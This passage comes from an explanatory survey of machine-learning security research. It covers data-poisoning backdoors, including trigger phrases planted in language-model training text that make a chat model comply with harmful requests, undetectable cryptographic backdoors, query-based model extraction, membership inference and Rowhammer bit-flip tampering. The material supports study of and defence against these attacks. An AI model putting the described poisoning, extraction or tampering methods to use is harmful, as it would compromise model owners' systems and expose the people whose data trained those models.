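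A linear classifier can also have a capacity of 0 if the data fill a convex region (one without gaps or dents) and every possible input, including those with triggers, lies inside it. Moving the boundary anywhere would then misclassify some normal inputs. The bank would come close to this if its ten facts appeared in every realistic combination and it rejected forms with any other combination. Dropping the promotional code would bring it closer. That would also remove a parameter, but removing the weight on income, which is also a parameter, would not help close the backdoor.

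More flexible models can have spare capacity even when the data cover every possible input. For example, a classifier might use one feature between 0 and 1 and be able to switch its decision up to 11 times along that range. If the real task needs only one switch, ten are left over. Each hidden exception takes two switches, one to enter it and one to leave, so an attacker has room for five, each small enough that normal data almost never land in it. A classifier limited to one switch would have no room for any.

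The theory assumes that some model in the class gets every normal example right. Loan data don't meet this assumption, because two applicants with identical answers can have different outcomes. When training has to accept some errors, an attacker may be able to plant an imperfect backdoor that adds only a few more errors, even in a model whose memorisation capacity is 0 by the strict definition.

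The number of poisoned examples sufficient for the attack in the proof depends on the model class and the attacker's desired success rate, but not on the amount of clean data. If 500 poisoned loans are enough, they are still enough after the bank adds another million genuine ones, because training in the proof must fit every record. A bank that tolerated some errors could outweigh the poisoned records with more clean data.

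Manoj and Blum also describe a defence for an owner who knows what kinds of trigger are possible. The owner trains the model to classify each example correctly with any of these triggers added. If the training set contains enough backdoor examples, every model will make errors, because the same triggered input has contradictory labels. In a trial on MNIST digits, the error from this training rose with the share of poisoned images. A high error is therefore a reason to inspect the data, though it could also mean that the model is too simple for the task.

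### How quickly models learn a backdoor

Memorisation capacity determines whether a backdoor can fit, but training may still not produce it. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured how readily it does. They trained classifiers to minimise

error on clean data + β × error on backdoor data + λ × size of the weights

and increased β gradually from 0 to 1. If the classifier starts to obey the trigger while β is still small, it learns the backdoor easily. The setting λ controls the strength of regularisation.

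They tested linear classifiers and a nonlinear support vector machine on pairs of image classes, such as handwritten 7s and 1s, usually with 10% of the training data poisoned. More strongly regularised classifiers generally learned the backdoor more slowly. With some settings, classifiers were highly accurate on clean images and the trigger mostly failed. According to one sentence in the paper, these settings use weak regularisation for linear classifiers, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results and its advice to regularise as much as possible.

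The arithmetic of a linear score supports that advice. A trigger of 3 by 3 pixels, each between 0 and 1, can shift the score by at most the sum of the absolute values of nine weights. It can therefore overturn a confident decision only if some of those weights are large, and regularisation discourages large weights. A trigger of 6 by 6 pixels can spread the same shift over 36 smaller weights. Cinà and colleagues found that larger triggers were easier to learn and left fewer safe settings, but larger triggers are also easier for a person to notice.

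Linear models also made the attack harder because a single trigger can't make them classify 7s as 1s and also 1s as 7s. Cinà and colleagues therefore had to use a different trigger for each class. A fixed pattern shifts a linear model's score in the same direction on every image, while in a neural network the pattern's effect can depend on the rest of the image.

They then compared two image networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on photographs in ten classes. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer.

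| Poisoned share of training data | Passes through the data | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% | 72.0% |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6% | 80.7% |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0% | 94.4% |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9% | 95.1% |

The larger network was more vulnerable every time, though the gap mostly closed when the attacker poisoned more of the data. It was also one or two percentage points more accurate on clean photographs, so it seems to have learned both the task and the backdoor better. This is some of the most direct evidence that model size can help an attacker, but two networks aren't enough to establish a trend, particularly as they differ in design as well as size.

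### Boosted trees and networks at an insurer

Insurance records resemble the bank's data more than photographs do. Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, planted backdoors in models that predict health insurance claims and models that detect car insurance fraud. For each task they trained a neural network and a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, the same kind of model as XGBoost.

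The health models were very easy to attack. The attackers' pattern combined ordinary details, such as a particular city, illness and job, with a falsely low claim. Adding one such record to about 11,000 genuine ones roughly halved the predicted claim for that record and hardly changed the models' overall error. The fraud models were much harder to attack. Attackers usually had to add more than 200 copies of a false record before the models classified it as legitimate.

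Kühlem and colleagues suspected that the health models were too complex for their data, so they trained smaller versions. They also made the fraud models larger.

| Model | Change in size | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trees, health claims | From 41 leaves per tree to 10 | Smaller models resisted better |
| Network, health claims | From 52,291 parameters to 2,641 | No apparent difference |
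| Trees, fraud | From 52 leaves per tree to 150 | No notable difference |
| Trees, fraud | To 500 leaves, with other limits loosened | Much less resistant |
| Network, fraud | From 701 parameters to 43,001 | Largest model slightly less resistant |

The results for trees fit the idea that simpler models are safer, but the result for the health network doesn't. Its original version had almost five times as many parameters as training records, and its smallest had about a quarter as many. If having more parameters than records made the network vulnerable, the original should have been clearly more vulnerable than the smallest. Kühlem and colleagues point out that they stopped training each network when it no longer improved on separate data, which may have limited the larger networks' effective capacity.

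The test of model size was also narrow. It added identical copies of one record and checked the prediction for that record, so it measured how easily a model memorises a single case. A useful backdoor has to work for other people who share the pattern. The full-sized health models did learn such patterns, but the test doesn't show whether the smaller versions would have learned them less well.

The fraud network was much harder to attack than the health network, but its small size (701 parameters) may not be the reason, since it remained fairly resistant when enlarged about sixtyfold. The health data also had fewer features than the fraud data, and some influential ones had rare values that made convenient triggers. Kühlem and colleagues suggest removing features that add little accuracy and that outsiders can easily manipulate.

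### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

A supplier who trains the whole model can do more than an attacker who controls only some of the training data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that such a supplier can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find, if certain standard problems in cryptography and statistics are as hard as researchers believe.

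One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that is easy to check but infeasible to forge without a secret key. The supplier adds a hidden check for a valid signature, which the supplier can insert by making small changes to an input. If the input contains one, the model gives the supplier's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves like the original. A customer who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

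An owner with access to the parameters might spot the signature check, but another construction hides the backdoor even from them. It concerns models that are linear over random features. Such a model converts the input into many random waves, each of the form cos(2π(g·x + b)) with randomly chosen g and b, and then fits an ordinary linear model to the results. The supplier fits the linear part honestly but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret direction built into it. Shifting an input along that direction reverses the sign of nearly every wave, which reverses the sign of the score. The numbers look like ordinary random ones to anyone who doesn't know the direction, even if they have the training data and all the parameters. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for a basic network with one hidden layer of random units.

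A linear model can therefore still have hidden behaviour, because that behaviour can come from the features it receives. The bank's logistic regression uses ten named facts and no random layer, so it can't contain this kind of backdoor. If the bank has the loan records, it can also repeat the training and should get practically the same 11 numbers. Someone who does need random features can avoid this particular attack by generating them independently. The proof shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that ordinary ones, planted through a few false records, are undetectable.

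### Poisoned documents in language models

Large language models learn from huge amounts of text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of this text to poison a model, which would make larger models harder to poison because they normally train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch.

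Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then a string of random words, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training text. They trained 72 models in all, three for each combination of settings. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably degraded.

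The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, which included more than 20 times as much clean text. To supply 0.1% of the largest model's training text, a share used in earlier work, an attacker would have had to publish about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

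Larger models weren't noticeably easier to poison either, since the smallest needed about as many poisoned documents as the largest. Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects might offset each other. A larger model is trained on more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. To separate model size from the amount of text, they trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual quantity, and the number of poisoned documents still mattered far more than their share. Cinà and colleagues couldn't have distinguished number from share, because they kept the dataset the same size, so a larger share always meant more poisoned examples.

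The pattern held for a less crude backdoor that made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The researchers resumed the model's training from a point partway through and varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, even when they varied the amount of clean data.

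These results cover models up to 13 billion parameters and fairly simple backdoors, so the figure of 250 may not apply to much larger models or more complicated behaviour. The figure also counts only poisoned documents that reach the training set, and a developer who filters web text may remove some before then. When Souly and colleagues continued training the language-switching model on clean text alone, the backdoor gradually weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, and could differ even between backdoors that had both worked almost perfectly at first.

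## Copying a model and recovering its training data

An attacker may be able to copy the bank's model, or learn whose loans the bank trained it on, just by sending queries and reading the answers. A small model takes fewer queries to copy than a large one, but it usually reveals less about the people in its training data.

### Eleven queries for eleven parameters

Take a linear regression with two features, ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and an attacker who knows none of the three parameters. Three queries are enough:

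- (0, 0) returns b
- (1, 0) returns b + w₁
- (0, 1) returns b + w₂

If the answers are 3, 5 and 2, then b = 3, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, and the copy is exact for every input.

With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, and each answer gives one linear equation. So d + 1 queries recover the model, as long as no equation can be derived from the others. The points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would fail because they lie on one line, so they reveal w₁ + w₂ but not the individual weights. With fewer than d + 1 queries, more than one set of weights always fits the answers. The queries can use realistic inputs instead of zeros and ones. For the bank's model, one ordinary application and ten copies of it, each with a different fact changed, would be enough.

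Logistic regression returns a probability p instead of the score z, but the attacker can undo the squeezing step:

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

This quantity is called the log-odds. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a score of about 2.2. After the conversion, the equations are linear again, so 11 queries recover the bank's 11 parameters.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this method to copy logistic regressions trained on several public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than a billionth. The number of training records doesn't affect how many queries are needed.

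The researchers also attacked two commercial services that train models on customers' data and answer queries for a fee. They targeted models in their own accounts, and every copy agreed with its original on all tested inputs.

| Service | Model | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 650 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, personal income | 1,485 |
| BigML | Decision tree, credit risk | 1,150 |
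| BigML | Decision tree, how people like their steak | 4,013 |

The digit model has 64 inputs and ten classes, so it has 10 × 65 = 650 parameters. Copying it cost seven cents. The credit tree has only 26 leaves but took more queries to copy, because the attacker can't solve equations to recover a tree and has to find each threshold by trying one value after another.

### Finding the kinks in a neural network

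A network's answers also give equations in its parameters, but these are nonlinear, and solving them may yield only an approximate copy. On one dataset, Tramèr and colleagues copied a five-class logistic regression with 530 parameters perfectly in 530 queries. Copying a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy still gave different answers from the original on a few inputs in ten thousand. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey, reports that such equation-solving attacks usually take one to four queries per parameter.

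*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) describes an attack that copies a network almost exactly. It uses the "max" step, which makes a network linear except where a hidden unit switches on or off. In the two-unit network from earlier, z = 5 max(0, x − 0.4) − 5 max(0, x − 0.6), an attacker who tries values of x in order sees the output stay flat up to 0.4, rise with a slope of 5, and go flat again at 0.6. The positions of the two kinks and the changes in slope are enough to rebuild the whole function.

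With more features, the attacker looks for an input at which one hidden unit is about to switch, then measures how much the slope changes in the direction of each feature. These changes are proportional to the sizes of the unit's weights, and the attacker uses further queries to determine the signs. After doing this for every unit in a layer, the attacker can calculate that layer's output and start on the next layer.

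| Model | Weights | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, 784 inputs | 784 | 785 |
| Network, 10 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 10 | 210 | 66,000 |
| Network, 80 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 20 | 4,020 | 370,000 |
| Network, 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 32 | 25,120 | 600,000 |
| Network, 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 | 100,480 | 3.0 million |

The top row follows from the d + 1 rule, and the others are measurements by Carlini and colleagues. Larger networks took more queries to copy, but the kind of model mattered more than its size. The smallest network has about a quarter as many weights as the linear model but took more than 80 times as many queries. Copying the largest network took three million queries and less than an hour of computing, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000004.

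The attack required knowledge of the network's architecture, the ability to submit any input, and outputs at full 64-bit precision. Researchers have since relaxed some of these conditions and attacked deeper networks. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) found in *Navigating the Deep* that earlier attacks could barely get past the third layer because of errors that become more serious with depth, such as mistaking a kink from a later layer for one in the layer under attack. After correcting for these errors, they recovered almost all the weights of two networks with eight layers of eight units. These networks have only about 7,000 and 25,000 parameters, far fewer than the one-layer network that researchers had copied five years earlier, so depth was a greater obstacle than parameter count.

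Keeping the architecture secret doesn't help much either, at least for small networks. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, guess that a layer has one unit, then two, then three, and watch for signs that a guess is right. If the guess is too high, for example, the weights they recover for the next layer end in zeros, one for each extra unit. They copied a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units using 8 to 14 million queries.

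These targets are all tiny compared with language models, but one part of a language model is as exposed as a linear regression. Its last layer uses only weighted sums to turn a few thousand internal numbers into a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The scores can therefore vary in only as many independent ways as there are internal numbers. This lets an attacker who collects enough sets of scores count the internal numbers and recover the layer's weights, up to a change of coordinates. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this to two of OpenAI's older models for less than $20. They did not recover any of the earlier layers.

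### Hiding, rounding and rationing the answers

The bank could return only "approved" or "refused". The attacker would then take one approved and one refused application and repeatedly halve the gap between them until they reached the boundary, where the score is zero. Twenty halvings shrink the gap about a millionfold. Doing this in different directions reveals the weights relative to one another, but not their overall scale, since doubling every parameter changes no decision. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to copy linear models this way, 50 times as many as when the models returned probabilities. Another method needed fewer queries. It repeatedly trained a copy and queried the points where the copy's predictions were least certain, reaching 99% agreement with the original after 827 queries.

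Hiding the scores protects networks far better. In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo reported what they believe is the first complete label-only copy of trained deep networks, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. The networks had 16 units per layer. Copying one with four hidden layers took about 5 billion queries. Copying one with six took about 100 billion, although it had only about 4% more parameters. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of random-noise inputs, but agreement on real images could differ. An earlier paper, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), argued that units that never switch off can make the previous label-only attack infeasible, and that numerical errors build up with depth. It is unclear how far these attacks will scale.

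Rounding should also hurt the attack on networks much more than the attack on logistic regressions, because the attack on networks measures tiny changes in slope from outputs with 64-bit precision. Rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on Tramèr and colleagues' attack on logistic regressions with several classes. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still worked much better than using labels alone. The attacker can limit the rounding error by choosing queries that return probabilities near 0.5. If the bank rounds to two places, a probability near 0.5 gives the score to within about 0.02, while the score from one near 0.99 can be off by 0.5 or more.

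OWASP points out that limiting the number of queries slows an attacker but doesn't stop them. At one query per minute, an attacker would need 11 minutes to copy the bank's logistic regression, more than five years to copy the largest network that Carlini and colleagues copied, and about 10,000 years to copy Ito and colleagues' smaller network. An attacker with many accounts could divide these times by the number of accounts. No query limit is useful for a model with 11 parameters, because an honest broker might send 11 applications in a morning.

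Some attackers copy a model to plan attacks on the original. Someone who has recovered the bank's weights knows which way to falsify each answer on the form and can test the application on the copy, without sending the bank any suspicious queries. The copy doesn't have to be exact. Tramèr and colleagues cite concurrent work in which copies that matched a network on only about 80% of inputs were good enough to develop attacks that also worked on the network.

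### Are forests harder to copy than linear models?

The July 2026 preprint *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* compares how easily an attacker can copy logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest from the labels they output. It concludes that linear models are more exposed and recommends random forests where copying is the main threat, but its figures support this only for text. The table shows how often each copy agreed with the original after 10,000 queries, using the better of the two query strategies for that model.

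| Data | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Small colour photographs | 72.5% | 71.0% |
| News articles | 95.1% | 73.4% |

The lower figure that the preprint stresses for the forest on news articles, 52.3%, comes from querying uncertain cases. An attacker who noticed that strategy failing could go back to random queries. The news forest was also a poor classifier, with 77% accuracy against 88% for logistic regression, so an attacker would have had less reason to copy it.

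The preprint has not been peer reviewed, ran each experiment only three times and included no neural networks. Its discussion also misquotes one of its evasion results as 78.0%, when the table has 55.6%. It is weak evidence about forests. Its attack on linear models is far from the best available, because it trained an approximate copy instead of solving for the weights.

### Who was in the training data

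Membership inference works because models usually fit their training records better than new ones. An attacker who already knows a person's details and outcome can measure the model's error for that person. If the error is unusually small, the person was probably in the training data.

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, tied this to overfitting with a short calculation. Suppose the error on any record lies between 0 and B, and the attacker guesses "member" with probability 1 − error/B. The attacker's advantage is the rate of correct "member" guesses on people in the training data minus the rate of false ones on everybody else, which works out as

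(average error on new records − average error on training records) / B

A classifier that correctly labels 100% of its training records and 80% of new ones gives the attacker an advantage of 0.2. If half the records the attacker asks about are members, the attacker guesses right 60% of the time. Yeom and colleagues also showed that a model can leak membership without overfitting, so a small gap between training and test accuracy doesn't prove that a model is safe.

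For linear regression, the gap between the errors on training records and new ones depends on the ratio of parameters to records. With 11 parameters, a million training loans and a truly linear relationship, the average squared errors on training and new loans differ by about 22 millionths of the noise level. With 20 training loans and normally distributed features, the average squared error is 0.45 times the noise level on the training loans and about 2.4 times on new ones. An 11-parameter model can therefore leak a lot of information about its training data if the bank has too few loans.

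Membership inference can also expose some people much more than average. If an extremely unusual income gives a borrower a leverage close to 1, the model predicts that borrower's outcome almost perfectly, so an attacker can infer that the borrower was very likely in the training data. The people most exposed are often the easiest to recognise.

### More parameters, less privacy?

Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *Parameters or Privacy*, proved that in overparameterised linear regression on normally distributed data, membership inference gets easier as parameters are added. Part of the reason is that the usual fit reproduces every training outcome exactly, but its weights are a combination of the training records, so the part of a new record that lies in any other direction doesn't affect its prediction. With 100 training records and 10,000 independent features, only about 1% of a new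 record's squared length lies in the directions the training records span. Predictions for people outside the training data are therefore close to zero, while predictions for people in it vary as much as their true outcomes, so an attacker can often tell the two groups apart without knowing the outcomes.

In the same setting, Tan and colleagues found that stronger ridge regularisation made overparameterised models more vulnerable. But a second paper from the group, *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (2022), describes cases where the link between size and leakage disappears or reverses. For a logistic regression with ridge regularisation and a particular structure of features, adding parameters while tuning the penalty improved both accuracy and privacy. Neural networks behaved similarly when the researchers stopped training early. Developers have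 to consider privacy when choosing the amount of regularisation, because the setting that gives the best accuracy may leak more.

Language models can leak whole passages of their training text. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, 2022) gave models the beginning of a passage from that text and checked whether they continued it word for word. Among models from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the same text, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages that a model completed by about 19 percentage points. Passages that appeared many times in the training text were also much easier to extract. The figure may not apply to current models, because the models tested are small and old by now and developers normally train larger models on more text.

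In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that a model could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. By that estimate, a model with a billion parameters can hold about 450 megabytes. If its training text has 20 billion word fragments, that is less than a fifth of a bit for each, so the model can't have memorised most of the text. The researchers predict that membership inference will fail on the typical passage when the training text is large enough.

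Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained many reference models with and without particular passages to learn how a passage's presence in the training data changes a model's behaviour. Their attack worked on models of up to a billion parameters, but under realistic training conditions it ranked a random passage from the training data above a random passage from outside it less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Like the average for loans, this result is a poor guide to the risk for rare or often repeated passages.

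### A linear regression that revealed genes

The 11 parameters in the bank's model take up 44 bytes when stored as 32-bit numbers, far too little to hold a list of borrowers. But an attacker may want only one fact about one person, and a linear model can help them infer it.

In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues studied a linear regression that predicts a patient's warfarin dose from age, height, weight, other medicines and two genes. An attacker who knows the dose and everything except the genes can work backwards through the formula to infer them. Suppose the formula predicts 40 milligrams a week from the other facts, each copy of a gene variant lowers the dose by 8, and the patient takes 24. Two copies of the variant fit best. Doses also vary for other reasons, so the attacker considers how common each variant is and picks the most probable. This method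 predicted patients' genetic markers better than guessing from demographic facts alone.

A larger model wouldn't necessarily be more vulnerable to this attack. The attack works because the genes affect the dose, and any accurate model has to reflect that. For the same reason, much of the risk also applies to patients who were never in the training data. Removing the genes from the model would prevent the attack, but it would also make the doses less accurate.

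Linear models can also leak faces from their training data. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a logistic regression that recognised 40 people from photographs of about 10,000 pixels. It had 412,160 parameters, roughly one per pixel for each person. They copied it closely with 41,216 queries, then searched for the image that the copy most confidently matched to each person, and obtained recognisable pictures of all 40. Running the same search on the original would have taken around 800,000 queries. They also attacked kernel logistic regression, a variant that stores training records and compares each input with them. By solving for its parameters, they recovered images close to the stored handwritten digits.

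### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training, whatever the type of model. The developer adds random noise, and the guarantee is that for any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set of possible models S,

P(training on the first gives a model in S) ≤ e^α × P(training on the second gives a model in S)

The number α, usually written ε, is called the privacy budget. It caps the advantage of every membership attack at (e^α − 1)/(e^α + 1), which is about 5% for a budget of 0.1 and 46% for 1. The cap also applies to unusual borrowers, whom a small average gap doesn't protect.

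The price depends on the number of weights. Consider a logistic regression with d weights and no constant, trained on n records whose feature vectors have a length of at most 1, with a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖₂² on the average loss. Changing one record can move the weights by a distance of at most 2/(nλ). The developer can hide this by adding noise in a random direction, with an average length of

2d / (nλα)

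With 10,000 records, λ = 0.01 and α = 1, the noise vector has an average length of 0.2 for ten weights and 1,000 for 50,000 weights. Most of that noise doesn't affect the score for any particular input, so the typical error in a score grows more slowly, in proportion to the square root of the number of weights. The error is about 0.07 for ten weights and 4.5 for 50,000, which is enough to overturn a prediction of 90%. The spam filter's owner would need about 70 times as many records to match the smaller model's error.

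To train a network privately, developers usually cap each record's influence on every training step and add noise to each parameter's update. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) found that larger pretrained language models generally did better when fine-tuned privately. The noise might be expected to hurt large models badly, because its total grows with the square root of the number of parameters while the capped signal doesn't. The privacy guarantee covered only the fine-tuning data, and the models had learned most of what they knew from other text without any noise.

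Protecting even a small model's training data can make the model less safe to use. Fredrikson and colleagues also trained differentially private versions of the warfarin model. In simulated clinical trials, the versions with privacy budgets tight enough to stop their attack produced doses that exposed patients to a higher risk of strokes, bleeding and death.

Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about individual training records, but it doesn't stop an attacker from copying the model. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero, which is perfectly private but just as easy to copy as any other linear model. If the bank added noise to its logistic regression, 11 queries would still reveal the noisy weights, though the copy would reveal no more about any borrower than the privacy budget allows.

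## Tampering with stored parameters and the software around them

Tampering with the bank's model, unlike copying it, changes its 11 parameters. The attacker edits them directly, in a file or in a computer's memory, so the common argument comes closest to being literally true for this kind of attack.

### One flipped bit

Computers usually store a parameter in 32 bits. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent E, and 23 hold the digits of a number m between 1 and 2. The stored value is

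± m × 2^(E − 127)

For 0.5, m is 1 and E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of those eight bits turns E into 254 and the value into 2^127, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the last bit of m changes the value by only 0.00000006.

Suppose 0.5 is the bank's weight on existing debts, on a scale where the average applicant has a 0. After the flip, the bank refuses anyone whose debts are even slightly above average, because their score is enormous, and approves anyone slightly below average, because their score is enormous and negative, regardless of the other nine facts. In a linear regression, the same flip would produce predicted losses of around 10³⁸ pounds.

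The top exponent bit is 0 in every number with a magnitude below 2, which includes nearly every weight in a typical linear model. Flipping that bit to 1 can make such a weight enormous. If the weight's magnitude is 2 or more, the flip shrinks it to almost nothing, which in effect removes the corresponding input from the model.

An attacker can flip bits in a model's memory without having permission to write to it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory cells so rapidly that cells in nearby rows leak charge and their bits flip. The attacker only needs to run a program on the same machine, for example as another customer of a cloud service.

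### Vulnerable parameters and the flips an attacker needs

*Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) studied single-bit flips in the parameters of 19 image networks. It classed a parameter as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could reduce the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. In 18 of the networks, roughly 40% to 50% of the parameters were vulnerable.

In the other network it was 99%, because the researchers had replaced the usual "max" step with a function that lets negative values through. The "max" step, which linear models lack, stops many flips from doing damage by turning huge negative values into zero.

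Making a network larger hardly changed the vulnerable share, so the number of vulnerable parameters grew with the network.

| Network | Parameters | Vulnerable to one flip |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 21,840 | 10,972 |
| Same, with layers twice as wide | 85,670 | 42,812 |
| Small colour photographs, narrow version | 197,726 | 92,058 |
| Same, with layers twice as wide | 776,394 | 363,630 |

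An attacker who can choose which bit to flip needs only one of these parameters, so the extra ones are of little use, but they matter to an attacker who can't choose. The image network VGG-16 has 138 million parameters and takes up about 550 megabytes, while the bank's model takes up 44 bytes. A flip at a random place in a machine's memory is therefore more than 12 million times as likely to hit VGG-16. A flip that lands in the bank's model has at least a 3% chance of hitting a top exponent bit, since one bit in 32 is a top exponent bit. Hong and colleagues conservatively put the chance of serious damage to VGG-16 at 1.3% per flip.

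They also simulated untargeted Rowhammer attacks on a program running VGG-16, using data on 12 sets of memory chips. On average, 15.6 of every 25 attacks damaged the model's accuracy, but the number ranged from 24 on the most vulnerable chips to one on another set. They left small models out of these simulations because such models have few places where a flipped bit would do damage. Having fewer parameters therefore does make a model safer against untargeted flips.

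Small size also slows an attacker who can target specific parameters, though not by much. The attacker has to find a faulty memory cell that lines up with a vulnerable parameter. In the simulations, this typically meant testing 64 rows of memory, which took about 13 seconds, for each of five large networks. The time was the same for all five because each had far more vulnerable parameters than the 1,024 positions a parameter can occupy in one page of memory. The bank's model fills only 11 of those positions, so the search might take about 90 times as long, or 20 minutes.

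### Attacks on graphics processors

Large networks usually run on graphics processors, which have their own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed in *GPUHammer* that Rowhammer works there too. They found eight bits they could flip on an Nvidia A6000 and tried four of them on five image networks with 16-bit weights. Two of the four lined up with the top exponent bit of a weight, where a flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. Flipping either one cut the networks' average accuracy from 71% to less than 0.1%, taking the most damaging of 50 attempts on each network. The other two lined up with bits that store a weight's digits, and flipping them had almost no effect. None of the bits lined up with the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, although Lin and colleagues expected a longer search to find some that did.

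The attack worked only with the memory's error correction turned off. Error correction stores extra bits that are used to repair any single wrong bit in a small block. Turning it on slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10%, and Nvidia recommended it as the main defence. In *GPUThor* (2026), Lin, Qu and colleagues produced about 7,000 times as many bit flips on the same type of processor. Sometimes two or three landed in one block, which is more than error correction can repair. With error correction on, the new attack crashed the processor about once an hour, and the researchers also showed that an attacker could gain administrator rights over the machine. Someone with those rights can replace any model on it, whatever its size.

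### Weights with fewer bits

Storing weights as 8-bit whole numbers prevents a bit flip from making a weight jump to 10³⁸, because flipping one bit can move a weight by at most 128 steps on a scale of 256 values. When Hong and colleagues converted a digit-recognition network with about 62,600 parameters to this format, no single flip reduced its accuracy by more than a tenth.

Other models remain fragile when their parameters are stored in 8 bits. Raghapur and Stamp (2026), in *On the Effect of Bit-Level Parameter Perturbations in Machine Learning*, tested a linear support vector machine that detects Android malware from 215 features. They repeatedly searched for the most damaging bit flip and applied it. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 94.2% after one flip, 79.5% after two and 57.4% after five. A detector that calls every app harmless would also score 57.4%, because that is the share of apps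 that were harmless.

| Model | Bits per weight | Chosen flips | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear malware detector, 215 weights | 8 | 5 | Accuracy falls from 98.7% to 57.4% |
| ResNet-18, about 12 million weights | 8 | 13 | Accuracy collapses |
| Five image networks, 26 to 138 million weights | 16 | 1 | Average accuracy falls from 71% to below 0.1% |
| Language models with billions of weights | 8 or 16 | 1 | Accuracy falls below chance on two standard tests |

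The ResNet-18 result comes from earlier work that Raghapur and Stamp cite. The language model result comes from *SBFA* (2025), which tested Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models. The number of flips needed doesn't rise with the number of weights.

Raghapur and Stamp conclude that classical models may be more vulnerable to this kind of tampering than neural networks. A network with two hidden layers, trained on the same malware data, lost accuracy more gradually when they searched all its layers for bits to flip. But when they searched only the 64 weights of its output layer, accuracy fell almost to chance within 13 flips. A thorough search of the whole network should have found those flips too, but theirs covered only the weights with the largest gradients, so they probably overestimated how well the network resists tampering.

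Flipping bits at random is a poor test of whether a model can resist an attacker who chooses which bits to flip. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly flipped about three in every 10,000 weight bits of a language model with 125 million parameters. Most of the 500 trials left the model close to normal, but 26 damaged it catastrophically. An owner who ran only a few trials could easily have missed the danger.

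### Detecting a changed parameter

An owner can use a cryptographic hash to detect tampering. The hash is a fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long, that a program computes from a file of any length. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint. The owner records the fingerprint when training ends and later computes it again to compare. The owner has to store the record where the attacker can't change it, or digitally sign it, because otherwise the attacker could replace both the file and its fingerprint.

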